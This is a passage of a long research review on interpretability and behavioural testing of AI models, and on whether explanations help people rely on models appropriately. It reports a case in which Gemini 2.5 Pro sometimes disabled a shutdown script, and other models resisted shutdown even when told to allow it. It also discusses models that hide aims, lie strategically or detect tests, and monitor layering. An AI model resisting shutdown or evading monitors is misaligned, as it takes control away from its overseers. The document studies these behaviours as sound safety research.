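All evidence that a model is reliable comes from particular conditions. Shen describes developers who trained early medical models on one hospital's data and wrongly concluded that the models would work at another. Durán and Jongsma report that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

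In an invented example, a model reads 98 per cent of scans from a new machine correctly, but only 60 per cent of those from an old one. At a hospital where 95 per cent of scans come from the new machine, its accuracy is about 96 per cent. At a hospital where 80 per cent come from the old machine, it falls to about 68 per cent. A tester who had recorded which machine made each scan could predict this fall without examining the model's internals, but one who did not suspect that the machine mattered would report 96 per cent and expect the same elsewhere.

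Testing can therefore deal with changes that testers foresee and can sample. It is most convincing for stable tasks with quick feedback, such as sorting post. It is less convincing when conditions change in ways testers did not foresee, and least convincing when the model behaves differently because it detects a test. Shen's point about determinism does not solve this last problem, because a test and a real request are different inputs, and the same function can return different outputs for them.

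Defenders of testing can reply that internal methods have the same weakness. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2021 study of BERT, a language model, in which researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron. On another data set, the neuron responded most to different kinds of sentences. They also cite DeepMind's work on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. After months of effort, researchers identified components that seemed to perform a particular task, but these did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

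The reply shows that an internal finding needs testing on new inputs as much as a behavioural result does, but the internal finding can still be more useful for choosing those inputs. Testers learned which unfamiliar pictures to try from the discovery about spoons, and would not have learned this from a high score on familiar pictures. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes a similarly practical view of medical models, and considers opacity a problem where it might stop them from working on new patients or stop doctors from making good decisions with them.

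Up to 2025, testing had the better practical record. Potts, who wants interpretability to succeed, wrote that gains in safety had come mostly from behavioural evaluation, adjustments to training and sound software design. His example is a version of GPT-4o that was extremely flattering to its users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found the problem in advance or helped fix it by analysing the model's internals. Behavioural tests hadn't stopped OpenAI from releasing the update either.

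If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model fail. He would still invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to become inadequate as models take on higher-stakes work and face more determined adversaries.

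## The view that internal methods must be judged task by task

Potts would rely on behavioural tests now and invest in interpretability for later. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team instead wants researchers to choose between internal and black-box methods by how well each performs on a particular task. The team once aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely, but now treats that as one bet among several. By November 2026, Barez and colleagues counted choosing methods by task among six main research programmes in the field.

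The team can't rule out that reverse-engineering would work with more time and money. It claims only that researchers can make AI safer without reverse-engineering, and that most of them would now do more good elsewhere. It cites several obstacles: sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing, other components compensate when researchers disable one, and current models reach many answers through long written reasoning and tool use. The team suspects that networks contain some legible structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics on which nobody has made much progress.

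In a companion post, Google DeepMind therefore chooses goals that an incomplete account of a model can serve. One is to work out whether a model that put a security flaw in important code was scheming or confused, which requires evidence about a single incident. Proving that a model is safe is not among the goals, because it would require evidence about everything the model might do.

### Proxy tasks

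The team starts from a real goal, such as finding aims that future AI systems hide. Nobody can test methods on future systems, so the team chooses a *proxy task*, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. For example, it might train a model to have a hidden aim and see whether colleagues who haven't been told the aim can find it. A proxy is good if success on it would make researchers more confident of reaching the goal.

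Another project addressed misleading cues that nobody can remove from training data, such as hints that the model is in training. As a proxy task, the researchers trained a model on data in which every example contained a misleading cue, and tried to stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data. Several methods failed before one worked, which was to delete directions for the unwanted concept from the model's activations during training.

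Researchers can also design a proxy task to include a difficulty they expect in the future. For example, people may one day be unable to judge the outputs of a system much more capable than they are. To imitate this, a task could forbid investigators to read a model's outputs and let them show the outputs only to a weaker model.

A method can score well on a bad proxy without serving the goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model openly reasons that it should lie. The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that lies strategically. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy could diverge from the goal, and to replace the proxy when it does.

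### A year of better reconstruction scores

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At first it measured progress by how closely the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but perfect reconstruction was unrealistic, and nobody knew what a somewhat smaller error would make possible. Neel Nanda, the team's leader, said in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that he had not learned much in the first half of 2024.

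The team then tried tasks that matter to people outside interpretability. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) expected that a probe using only a few autoencoder features would detect harmful requests more robustly than an ordinary probe, but it did worse on unfamiliar inputs. Other groups reported poor results for steering models and removing knowledge from them. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness.

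Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of research on sparse autoencoders, though they kept them as a tool. They reasoned that if the method were a great advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where it beat simple alternatives, but no single result decided the matter. They still saw value in work on the method's known defects, but advised others to spend much less effort on reconstruction scores.

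Sam Marks, a co-author of the study of hiring bias, objected that the harmful-request experiment instead tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts. That could be false even if an autoencoder captured every concept perfectly. Marks therefore took the result as evidence about the usefulness of interpretability in general. Nanda, whose team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved, replied that sparse autoencoders should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful requests. He thought the gap between them and ordinary probes implied that they had failed to find the right concept. His reply is enough for someone choosing a tool, but it does not establish why sparse autoencoders failed here.

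### Known targets and unexpected findings

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, found in these results that sparse autoencoders tend to do worse than other methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, set 113 tasks of this kind, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Probes on autoencoder features added nothing to probes on the model's own activations. Peng and colleagues suggest that this is because the autoencoder's reconstruction loses some of the information in those activations. Asking for the concept in the prompt works well for steering because developers train models to follow instructions.

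The successes come from tasks where the goal is to find the concepts themselves. For example, researchers used a sparse autoencoder to list concepts in news headlines that predicted how many readers each headline attracted. A probe can't produce such a list, because researchers must first specify the concept it should detect. Google DeepMind makes the same distinction between discovering the unexpected and studying a known target.

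Claims of discovery also need a baseline. Smith and colleagues learned from their autoencoders that their harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket, but Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in data with simpler methods. Arcuschin and colleagues' program for finding biases also lists candidate concepts, which it gets from a language model that is given only the inputs.

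Marks attributes about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems nobody anticipated, and expects more from cases in which investigators know what they are looking for but have no data that isolates it. Suppose one model reports what it believes and another reports what people believe. If people supply the labels, both models' answers match every label, so no probe trained on those labels can tell the models apart. In an earlier experiment, Marks and colleagues used autoencoder features to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without any data labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work too. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than it looked, but still thinks few other methods could solve a harder version.

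### Trying the simplest method first

The team's other rule is to start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, probing, and steering. They recommend building something more elaborate only after these have failed.

In its main example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of mathematics problems on a computer. A message told the model that the machine would shut down when it requested the next problem, before it had finished the series. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, and models in this setting sometimes did so even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, and it seemed confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They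 ended the investigation there, without examining the model's internals.

Changing the prompt tested the explanation that the written reasoning had suggested, so the result doesn't depend on the model having described its reasons faithfully. But it may not extend to other models, since the research group Palisade found that some Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction. The case was also fairly easy because the model wrote down its difficulty.

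The team used to think that white-box methods were inherently more rigorous, but no longer does. Forcing a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" was the best available way to extract secret knowledge. Simple internal methods often suffice too. When Anthropic wanted a model to stop recognising tests, sparse autoencoders did no better than a steering direction from one pair of prompts. The rule still allows complex methods. A laboratory that has already trained cross-layer transcoders can use them with little extra effort, and the team would welcome any reverse-engineering result that performed better on an important task.

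### A partly independent signal

Nanda argued in May 2025 that neither internal nor black-box methods were likely to provide highly reliable safeguards against AI far more capable than people. He was responding to an argument like Amodei's, which he had once accepted. It holds that a deceptive model can easily produce reassuring outputs, but that it would be much harder for it to disguise its internal computation. Nanda thinks this argument holds internal methods to a lower standard than black-box ones. Internal tools miss features, and researchers have no known correct answer to check their results against. A capable model might also learn to make its computation unreadable. Nanda told Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of reverse-engineering is probably dead.

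He still wants internal methods as one of several safeguards, because their errors may differ from those of other methods. Suppose a language model reading another model's reasoning catches 90 of 100 harmful actions, and a probe catches 60. If their errors are independent, the probe will catch about 6 of the 10 that the language model missed, bringing the total to about 96. The total stays at 90 if the probe catches only actions that the language model also catches.

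The benefit also depends on how developers combine the two. Nanda suggests using probes as a cheap first layer and running a more expensive check when a probe detects something. With the same figures, this arrangement would catch only 54 of the 100 actions, because the reader would never see the 40 that the probe missed. Developers can make the probe more sensitive, though this causes more false alarms. Even then, a probe used as a first layer mainly saves money. To catch more, developers have to let either method raise the alarm by itself.

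### The case for understanding

Some critics think that proxy tasks select for the wrong kind of research. Working with a model's internals takes extra effort, and under the pragmatic approach the results must compete with those of methods that need less of it. These critics expect researchers to abandon work that taught them something about a model but performed worse than a baseline. Better scores may become the only progress that anyone recognises.

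Another objection is that the uses of basic science are seldom clear in advance. A commenter on the team's post doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. The team wants its own research to be useful within roughly that period. In a more modest example from interpretability, Potts points out that the discovery of induction heads later led to better state-space models, a different type of network from the transformer.

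*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) questions the inference from success on a proxy to success on the goal. Success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. The faulty lie detector's score does not meet this condition, because it is the same whether the detector has found deception or only open admissions of it. Testing the detector on new kinds of lie would help only if someone thinks of the kinds on which it fails.

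Leo Gao, a co-author of OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, defends complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025. He compares it to using a debugger, which shows programmers a program's whole state and often exposes several mistaken assumptions at once, whereas printing a few values gives them only a little information at a time. If people know why a safety method works, Gao also expects it to last longer, or at least to give some warning before it fails.

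Gao argues that the ambitious programme has its own measures of progress. Researchers can replace a model's activations with those predicted from written explanations of its features, and check whether the model still performs as well. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest of these tests, so progress means passing gradually stricter ones. As evidence of progress, Gao compares the indirect object circuit, whose attention heads have 64 channels each, with circuits in sparse models that explain behaviour of similar complexity using about half a dozen channels and neurons. But Drori's small, unfaithful circuits show that circuit size is also a proxy that can mislead.

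A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that the goal is coherent. The commenter argues that no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that being certain of the answer to even one question would require knowing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. If the aim is only to give more robust answers than simpler methods, the commenter sees little reason to distinguish it from the pragmatic programme.

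Google DeepMind replies to its critics that a proxy task can test understanding. The task can be to check any prediction that follows from a hypothesis and might prove false. If one direction in a model's activations controls refusal, for example, deleting it should make the model comply with harmful requests. The team expects a new method to beat the alternatives, but a claim to understand something needs only to lead to nontrivial predictions that succeed.

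This answers the complaint about baselines in principle. But the team thinks most contributions to safety are methods, since facts about today's models may not hold for later ones. Much of its research would therefore still have to beat a baseline.

The team partly concedes the argument from basic science. It accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. It recommends exploring for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, then looking for a task that confirms the finding. One such project, on why models invent facts, found features that activate for people and things the model can recall facts about. Strengthening or weakening these features changed whether the model answered or replied that it didn't know. But the team also describes a project on the character that chatbots adopt, whose researchers explored for a month or two without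 a clear goal before they found a useful direction in the activations. It acknowledges that the project might have failed if they had started with proxy tasks.

### Lipton's goals as comparisons

Lipton asked anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation to state its objective and give evidence that it serves that objective. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a similar standard for the whole field, and would judge findings by the decisions and interventions they make possible outside interpretability research. The pragmatic programme adds a competitor. A method's *uplift* is how much better people do at a task with it than with the best available alternative. Applied to Lipton's list, this gives comparisons such as the following:

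| Goal | What to measure | Alternative to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | How often people accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones | The output with the model's record of accuracy |
| Causality | How many hypotheses drawn from the model survive an experiment | Hypotheses from simple statistics or from experts |
| Transferability | How well investigators predict failures on unfamiliar inputs | More behavioural tests at the same cost |
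| Informativeness | How well people do a task with an internal readout | The model's answer and its own explanation |
| Fair and ethical decisions | How many biases investigators find or remove | Changing details of the input, or instructing the model |

Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a table of results with tasks as rows and methods as columns. Some results for the fairness row already exist, and they differ by task. Internal edits beat written instructions in hiring but not on most of the realistic medical tasks, a difference that a general verdict on internal methods would hide.

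These comparisons require tasks with known answers, yet people most need interpretability where they can't check the answer otherwise. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) accepts this mismatch as largely unavoidable and proposes testing explanation methods on questions about unusual behaviour whose causes researchers can confirm by changing the prompt. A method that fails these tests is unlikely to deserve trust on harder cases. Passing them is weaker evidence about a method's reliability, because the causes that researchers can confirm by changing a prompt may differ from those that investigators look for inside a model.

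## Trust: whether explanations lead people to rely on a model when they should

Researchers can test directly whether explanations lead people to rely on a model when they should. They choose questions with known answers, show people the model's answers with or without explanations, and record which answers people accept. In many studies, researchers instead ask people how much they trust the model, but that feeling may have little to do with the model's quality.

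In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) distinguish trust, an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, a property of the model. Like Shen, they define both in relation to a contract that states what the model should do. A model is trustworthy if it can keep the contract. A person trusts it if they believe it will and accept the risk that it won't. Their trust is *warranted* only if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so making the model worse would reduce the trust.

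Their example is a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Good interfaces and accurate models often go together, since a well-funded developer may produce both. But this user would still trust the model if its accuracy collapsed, so the trust is unwarranted even while the model performs well. Lipton's "ease of mind" can be unwarranted in the same way.

Jacovi and colleagues identify two sources of warranted trust. *Extrinsic* trust comes from the model's behaviour, such as its results on a good test. *Intrinsic* trust comes from the model's reasoning. It requires users to understand that reasoning and to have some idea of what good reasoning would be. For example, a lay person can follow a small decision tree for a specialist task and still be unable to tell whether it is sensible.

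### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Reliance is easier to observe than trust. People rely on a model appropriately if they accept its correct answers and reject its wrong ones. In an invented example, people who see only a model's answers accept 80 per cent of the correct ones and 50 per cent of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90 per cent of the correct ones and 75 per cent of the wrong ones. Acceptance has risen, and a survey would probably find that trust has too. But the gap between the two rates, which measures how well people tell correct answers from wrong ones, has fallen from 30 points to 15.

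The explanations could still improve decisions overall. If the model is right with probability p, and people accept right answers at rate a and wrong answers at rate b, their share of correct decisions is

pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

If a model is right half the time, the explanations lower the share of correct decisions from 65 to 57.5 per cent. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, they raise the share from 77 to 83.5 per cent, because most of the extra answers that people accept are right. They make no overall difference when the model is right about 71 per cent of the time. People who accepted every answer from the better model would be correct 90 per cent of the time without reading any explanations. Researchers therefore have to report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, because people can make better decisions overall just by deferring to the model more.

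### Experiments before language models

Leavitt and Morcos complained in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that many researchers designed explanations for people without testing the explanations in controlled experiments. The experiments they found had discouraging results. In one, saliency maps did not help people predict a network's answers to questions about pictures. In another, the maps helped only slightly.

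Transparent models did not guarantee better judgement either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists placed unwarranted trust in models, although they partly understood the mathematics. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system's recommendations, whether or not they were correct.

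### Explanations and visible reasoning from language models

Those experiments mostly used heat maps, scores or simple formulas. Language models generate explanations in fluent prose, which could help people find mistakes or simply persuade them to accept the output.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with the help of a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether Theta's answers included an explanation and whether they included links to sources, and gave participants no feedback.

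*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used harder problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished secondary school, so they knew some of the science but could seldom solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Each of five groups of 25 people saw different material with the answers.

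| Experiment | Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67 | 78 | −11 |
| | Explanation | 78 | 83 | −5 |
| | Sources | 73 | 68 | 5 |
| | Explanation and sources | 80 | 77 | 3 |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| | Full reasoning | 75 | 54 | 21 |
| | Summary of the reasoning | 66 | 51 | 15 |
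| | Argument for the answer | 74 | 58 | 16 |
| | Arguments for and against | 68 | 47 | 21 |

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw only the answers accepted more wrong ones than right ones, because the experiment used questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, and Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the answer was right and had no sources, the share who wanted to ask one fell from 71 per cent without an explanation to 28 per cent with an explanation.

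Sources had a better effect, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones, even though people clicked on them only about a quarter of the time. People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did this, for example by giving population figures that refuted the conclusion.

Palod and colleagues conclude that only reading arguments for and against an answer made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their figures show that reading the full reasoning helped as much. People who read it accepted many more right answers than those who saw answers alone, and no more wrong ones. The difference between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was therefore as large as in the group that read both sides. The group that read both sides did accept the smallest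 share of wrong answers, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a fall from 54 to 47 per cent could easily be chance.

The same participants rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83 per cent of the one-sided arguments and 57 per cent of the full reasoning traces. DeepSeek R1 produced the reasoning on the way to its answer, but a different model wrote the arguments afterwards. So participants' sense of understanding was a poor guide to where an explanation came from.

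Seeing a model's reasoning can also lead people to neglect what they know themselves. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to act as hiring managers and predict whether candidates would be hired. Participants judged each candidate from ratings of education and experience, first alone and then with a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro. After 20 candidates, they also received a rating of personality fit, which mattered more than either education or experience, and learned that the AI did not have it.

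With this extra information, people who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI 77 per cent of the time, while those who saw brief or extensive reasoning agreed 81 to 82 per cent of the time. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18 points without visible reasoning, 16 with brief reasoning and 15 with extensive reasoning. Chen and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning made people underuse their own knowledge. The higher agreement supports this, but the smaller improvement is weaker evidence, because visible reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate in the first 20 rounds, which left less room for improvement.

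### Explanations that people can check

In Kim and colleagues' study, sources worked better than explanations, perhaps because people can check an answer against a source. Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that explanations help only when they let people verify the answer. The best evidence for this idea comes from *concept bottleneck models*, which first detect a few named concepts in an input and then base their prediction on those concepts alone.

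In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested concept bottleneck models in two studies with 705 people in total. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. The model used six concepts, such as time pressure and a request for a reply, and was right about eight of every ten emails. People were correct 76 per cent of the time without help, 81 per cent when they saw the model's verdict, and 83 per cent when they also saw which concepts it had detected. The last two figures do not differ significantly.

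The concepts did help when the model was wrong. On those emails, people who saw only the verdict were correct 55 per cent of the time, and people who also saw the concepts were correct 68 per cent of the time. The overall figures imply that both groups accepted about 87 per cent of the model's right verdicts. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong verdicts was therefore about 42 points without the concepts and 55 with them. This is what appropriate reliance requires, although the improvement on wrong verdicts only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047).

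The other study asked people to tell two species of sparrow apart, using concepts such as a striped chest. People could also use controls to correct a concept and see how the model's prediction changed. Bogani and colleagues conclude that such models can improve decisions more than a prediction alone, but only if the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively use the controls. The last condition makes the benefit hard to interpret, because people who choose to use the controls may also be more careful.

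Being able to correct the model seems to matter for experts too. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who could only view a model's concepts agreed with it 81 per cent of the time, although its accuracy was about 70 per cent. Experts who could change the concepts agreed with its initial predictions 66 per cent of the time and made more accurate decisions. Changing concepts made lay people agree with the model more, but it made them more accurate only when the model was poor. A rate of agreement close to the model's accuracy is weak evidence of good judgement, since someone could reach it by accepting 70 per cent of predictions at random.

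People's preferences are a poor guide to which format makes checking easiest. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted single errors in reasoning by GPT-5 and showed it to 50 people in six formats. The most popular format set out a plan before the solution. With that format, people raised false alarms on 19 per cent of correct examples and located 57 per cent of the planted errors, compared with 8 per cent and 95 per cent for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Each figure rests on at most a few dozen judgements, and people saw the same problem in all six formats, so a correct version may have helped them find the error in another.

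Even when people can check a model's reasoning, they may trust it wrongly if they already agree with its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people trust a chain of reasoning more when they agree with its conclusion, and that those who miss an error in it continue to trust it.

### What mechanistic findings have contributed

No published experiment appears to show that a mechanistic finding led users or auditors to rely on a model more appropriately. The concept bottleneck results come closest, but developers built those models to display their concepts, so nobody had to reverse-engineer them.

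The nearest test with an ordinary language model is *Neural Transparency* by Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025). They built an interface for people who design chatbots by writing a *system prompt*, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. For each trait, such as empathy, sycophancy or toxicity, they computed a direction in the activations of a small Llama model, using the same difference between averages as in steering. The interface measured how far a user's prompt moved the activations along each direction and showed the predicted personality in a circular chart before the user started chatting.

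Users of the chart trusted the chatbot significantly more than people who used an ordinary chatbot interface, and they responded enthusiastically, but they did not change how they revised their prompts. Karny and colleagues could analyse 15 traits, and they also report that people misjudged 11 of them. But the researchers compared people's expectations with the activation scores, so a mismatch could mean that the scores were wrong about the chatbot's behaviour.

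The result shows that people felt more trust. To find out whether that trust was warranted, researchers would have to make the chatbot worse, or the chart less accurate, and see whether trust fell. An earlier interface used probes to show people what a model had inferred about their demographics, and let them change those inferences. It improved transparency and user experience, but this too is little evidence of whether people accepted the right outputs. Neither interface tests reverse-engineering, because both only read traits from activations.

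Most users would struggle to gain intrinsic trust from a circuit, because they do not know what a good circuit looks like. An expert could judge it for them. Jacovi and colleagues count expert opinion as a source of extrinsic trust, which does not require users to understand the evidence. Users would still need a reason to trust the experts. The important measurement is then whether experts who see mechanistic findings approve good models and reject bad ones more reliably than experts who see only test results.

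### Confidence scores and track records

A mechanistic explanation provides uplift only if it helps people more than simpler aids do, such as a display of the model's confidence. Confidence is *calibrated* when it matches accuracy, so that answers given with 80 per cent confidence, for example, are right 80 per cent of the time. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2020) in which confidence scores improved the calibration of people's trust but not the accuracy of their decisions.

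Suppose a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers, each with 80 per cent confidence. About 20 will be wrong, but the scores don't show which. Someone who would be right 60 per cent of the time alone should accept all 100 unless they have other evidence that a particular answer is wrong, such as a source, an inconsistency or their own knowledge. Confidence scores help more when they vary widely, because people can then accept the confident answers and check the rest.

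The confidence language models state in their answers is often too high. According to *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), it works more like a yes-or-no check on whether an answer looks plausible, and does not reflect errors that a probe can detect. A probe might therefore give a better confidence score.

Track records are another aid that is easy to provide. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments in which people discussed reasoning questions with an assistant that was instructed to argue for a particular answer. The researchers varied how often that answer was right. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted consistently helpful models 67 per cent of the time and consistently unhelpful ones 21 per cent. Without this feedback, they did not learn to tell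 the two apart, and the unhelpful models persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the helpful ones.

People rarely get such feedback when they ask about law, health or history. A developer or an independent tester could publish the model's accuracy instead. Jones and colleagues cite several experiments in which people relied more on systems with a higher stated accuracy.

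A good record can also lead people to accept an assistant's occasional errors. In the first experiment, with 123 students and GPT-4.5, the last question was one the student had felt unsure about. One group had already seen the assistant give four correct answers out of four, and it persuaded 96 per cent of them when it then argued for a false answer. Even an assistant that had been wrong four times out of four persuaded 61 per cent of students on the last question. In their ratings afterwards, students could tell that an assistant had often been wrong, but not whether it had made mistakes or followed instructions to mislead them.

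### An experiment that would settle the matter

None of these experiments compares a mechanistic explanation with the cheaper aids on the same answers. Such a comparison needs a task that people cannot easily do themselves and a real cost for mistakes, because otherwise, Jacovi and colleagues argue, it does not measure trust. One of the few existing language tasks that they consider suitable is to read the report of a clinical trial and decide whether a treatment had a significant effect. Researchers could pay medically trained readers for correct decisions and assign them at random to see a model's answer with one of the following:

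- nothing else
- a calibrated confidence score and the model's record on similar reports
- the model's own explanation, with links to the relevant passages
- an account of the mechanism that produced the answer, which researchers have already tested by intervention
- an equally plausible account that someone wrote without access to the model's internals

The invented account would show whether people respond to what a mechanistic explanation contains or only to how it looks. The researchers should give all groups the same amount of time and include the resources needed to produce each aid in the comparison.

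Halfway through, the researchers would secretly replace the model with one that has a planted fault, such as copying the trial authors' conclusion and ignoring their data. They would generate new explanations for the faulty model but leave the original model's track record in place, as would happen if a developer updated a model without retesting it. Jacovi and colleagues propose this kind of manipulation as a test of warranted trust, which should fall when the model gets worse.

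The experiment would have to be large. Suppose people accept about 80 per cent of right answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones, a gap of 20 points. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference in that gap between two groups would require roughly 2,500 judgements of right answers and 2,500 of wrong ones in each group. If each reader judged ten of each, that would take at least 250 readers per group, compared with the 25 in Palod and colleagues' study.

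Mechanistic explanations would pass the test if readers who saw them had a larger gap than every other group and their acceptance of wrong answers rose least after the researchers introduced the fault. If these readers did better than those who saw only the answer, but no better than those who saw confidence scores or sources, developers could get the same benefit without reverse-engineering the model.

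## Causality: causes inside the model and causes in the world

Researchers who test a mechanism by intervention are making a causal claim about the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) defines the whole field as the search for components that are causally responsible for a network's behaviour. When Lipton listed causality as a goal, he meant causes in the world, which a model can help researchers form hypotheses about.

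In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk. Lipton discusses this example under transferability, but it also shows how much the causes of a model's prediction can differ from the causes of the outcome in the world.

Suppose 20 per cent of pneumonia patients with asthma would die on an ordinary ward, but only 5 per cent would die in intensive care. A hospital sends all its pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care. It treats those without asthma on an ordinary ward, where 10 per cent die. A model trained on the hospital's records, which omit treatment, will learn that the risk of death is 5 per cent with asthma and 10 per cent without.

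Fully reverse-engineering this model would show that asthma lowers the predicted risk by 5 percentage points. Researchers could confirm this by changing the asthma entry and watching the output fall. The finding would be true and causal, but only about the model. For patients on the same ward, asthma raises the risk of death by 10 points. Reverse-engineering would not explain the difference, because the model was never given information about intensive care.

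The account could still be useful, because a doctor who read it would probably find the rule odd and ask how hospitals treat people with asthma. The answer would have to come from the doctor's own knowledge or from treatment records. Even a statistician could not work out from those records how risky an ordinary ward is for asthma patients, because this hospital never put any of them there. Estimating that risk would take data from another hospital and an assumption that the two hospitals' patients were otherwise comparable.

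### Testing a claim about the model

The simplest causal test is to switch off part of a network and see whether the output changes. This can show that a part matters without showing what information it carries. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small language model questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals, almost nothing changed, because the neurons had nearly the same values on every question. The model depended on the neurons' signal, but there was no evidence that the signal helped it choose between cities.

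An *interchange intervention* is a form of activation patching that tests a more specific claim, that the network follows a particular algorithm. Researchers write down the algorithm they think the network follows, including its intermediate variables, and guess where the network stores one of them. They then take the activation at that place from a run on one input, the source, and insert it into a run on another, the base. The algorithm predicts exactly what the network should then output.

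In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used this method on Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model. They told Alpaca to say yes only if an amount fell between two limits. One hypothesis was that the model checks each limit separately and says yes if both checks pass. The following invented pair of questions shows how a swap can test this.

| | Limits | Amount | Above the lower limit? | Below the upper limit? | Answer |
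|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | $2 to $6 | $7 | Yes | No | No |
| Source | $4 to $9 | $3 | No | Yes | No |
| Base with the source's upper-limit check | | | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The right answer to both questions is no. But if Alpaca makes the two checks, inserting the source's result for the upper limit should change the base's answer to yes. A swap that only carried over the source's final answer would leave the base's answer at no.

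Researchers repeat this for many pairs and calculate the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), which is the share of swaps after which the network does what the algorithm predicts:

IIA = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[network's output after swap i = algorithm's output after swap i]

Here N is the number of swaps, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they do not.

A network may spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information, so swapping whole neurons would disturb too much. *Distributed alignment search* instead learns which part of the activation to swap. If b is the base's activation and s is the source's, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, write the new activation as

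(I − QᵀQ)b + QᵀQs

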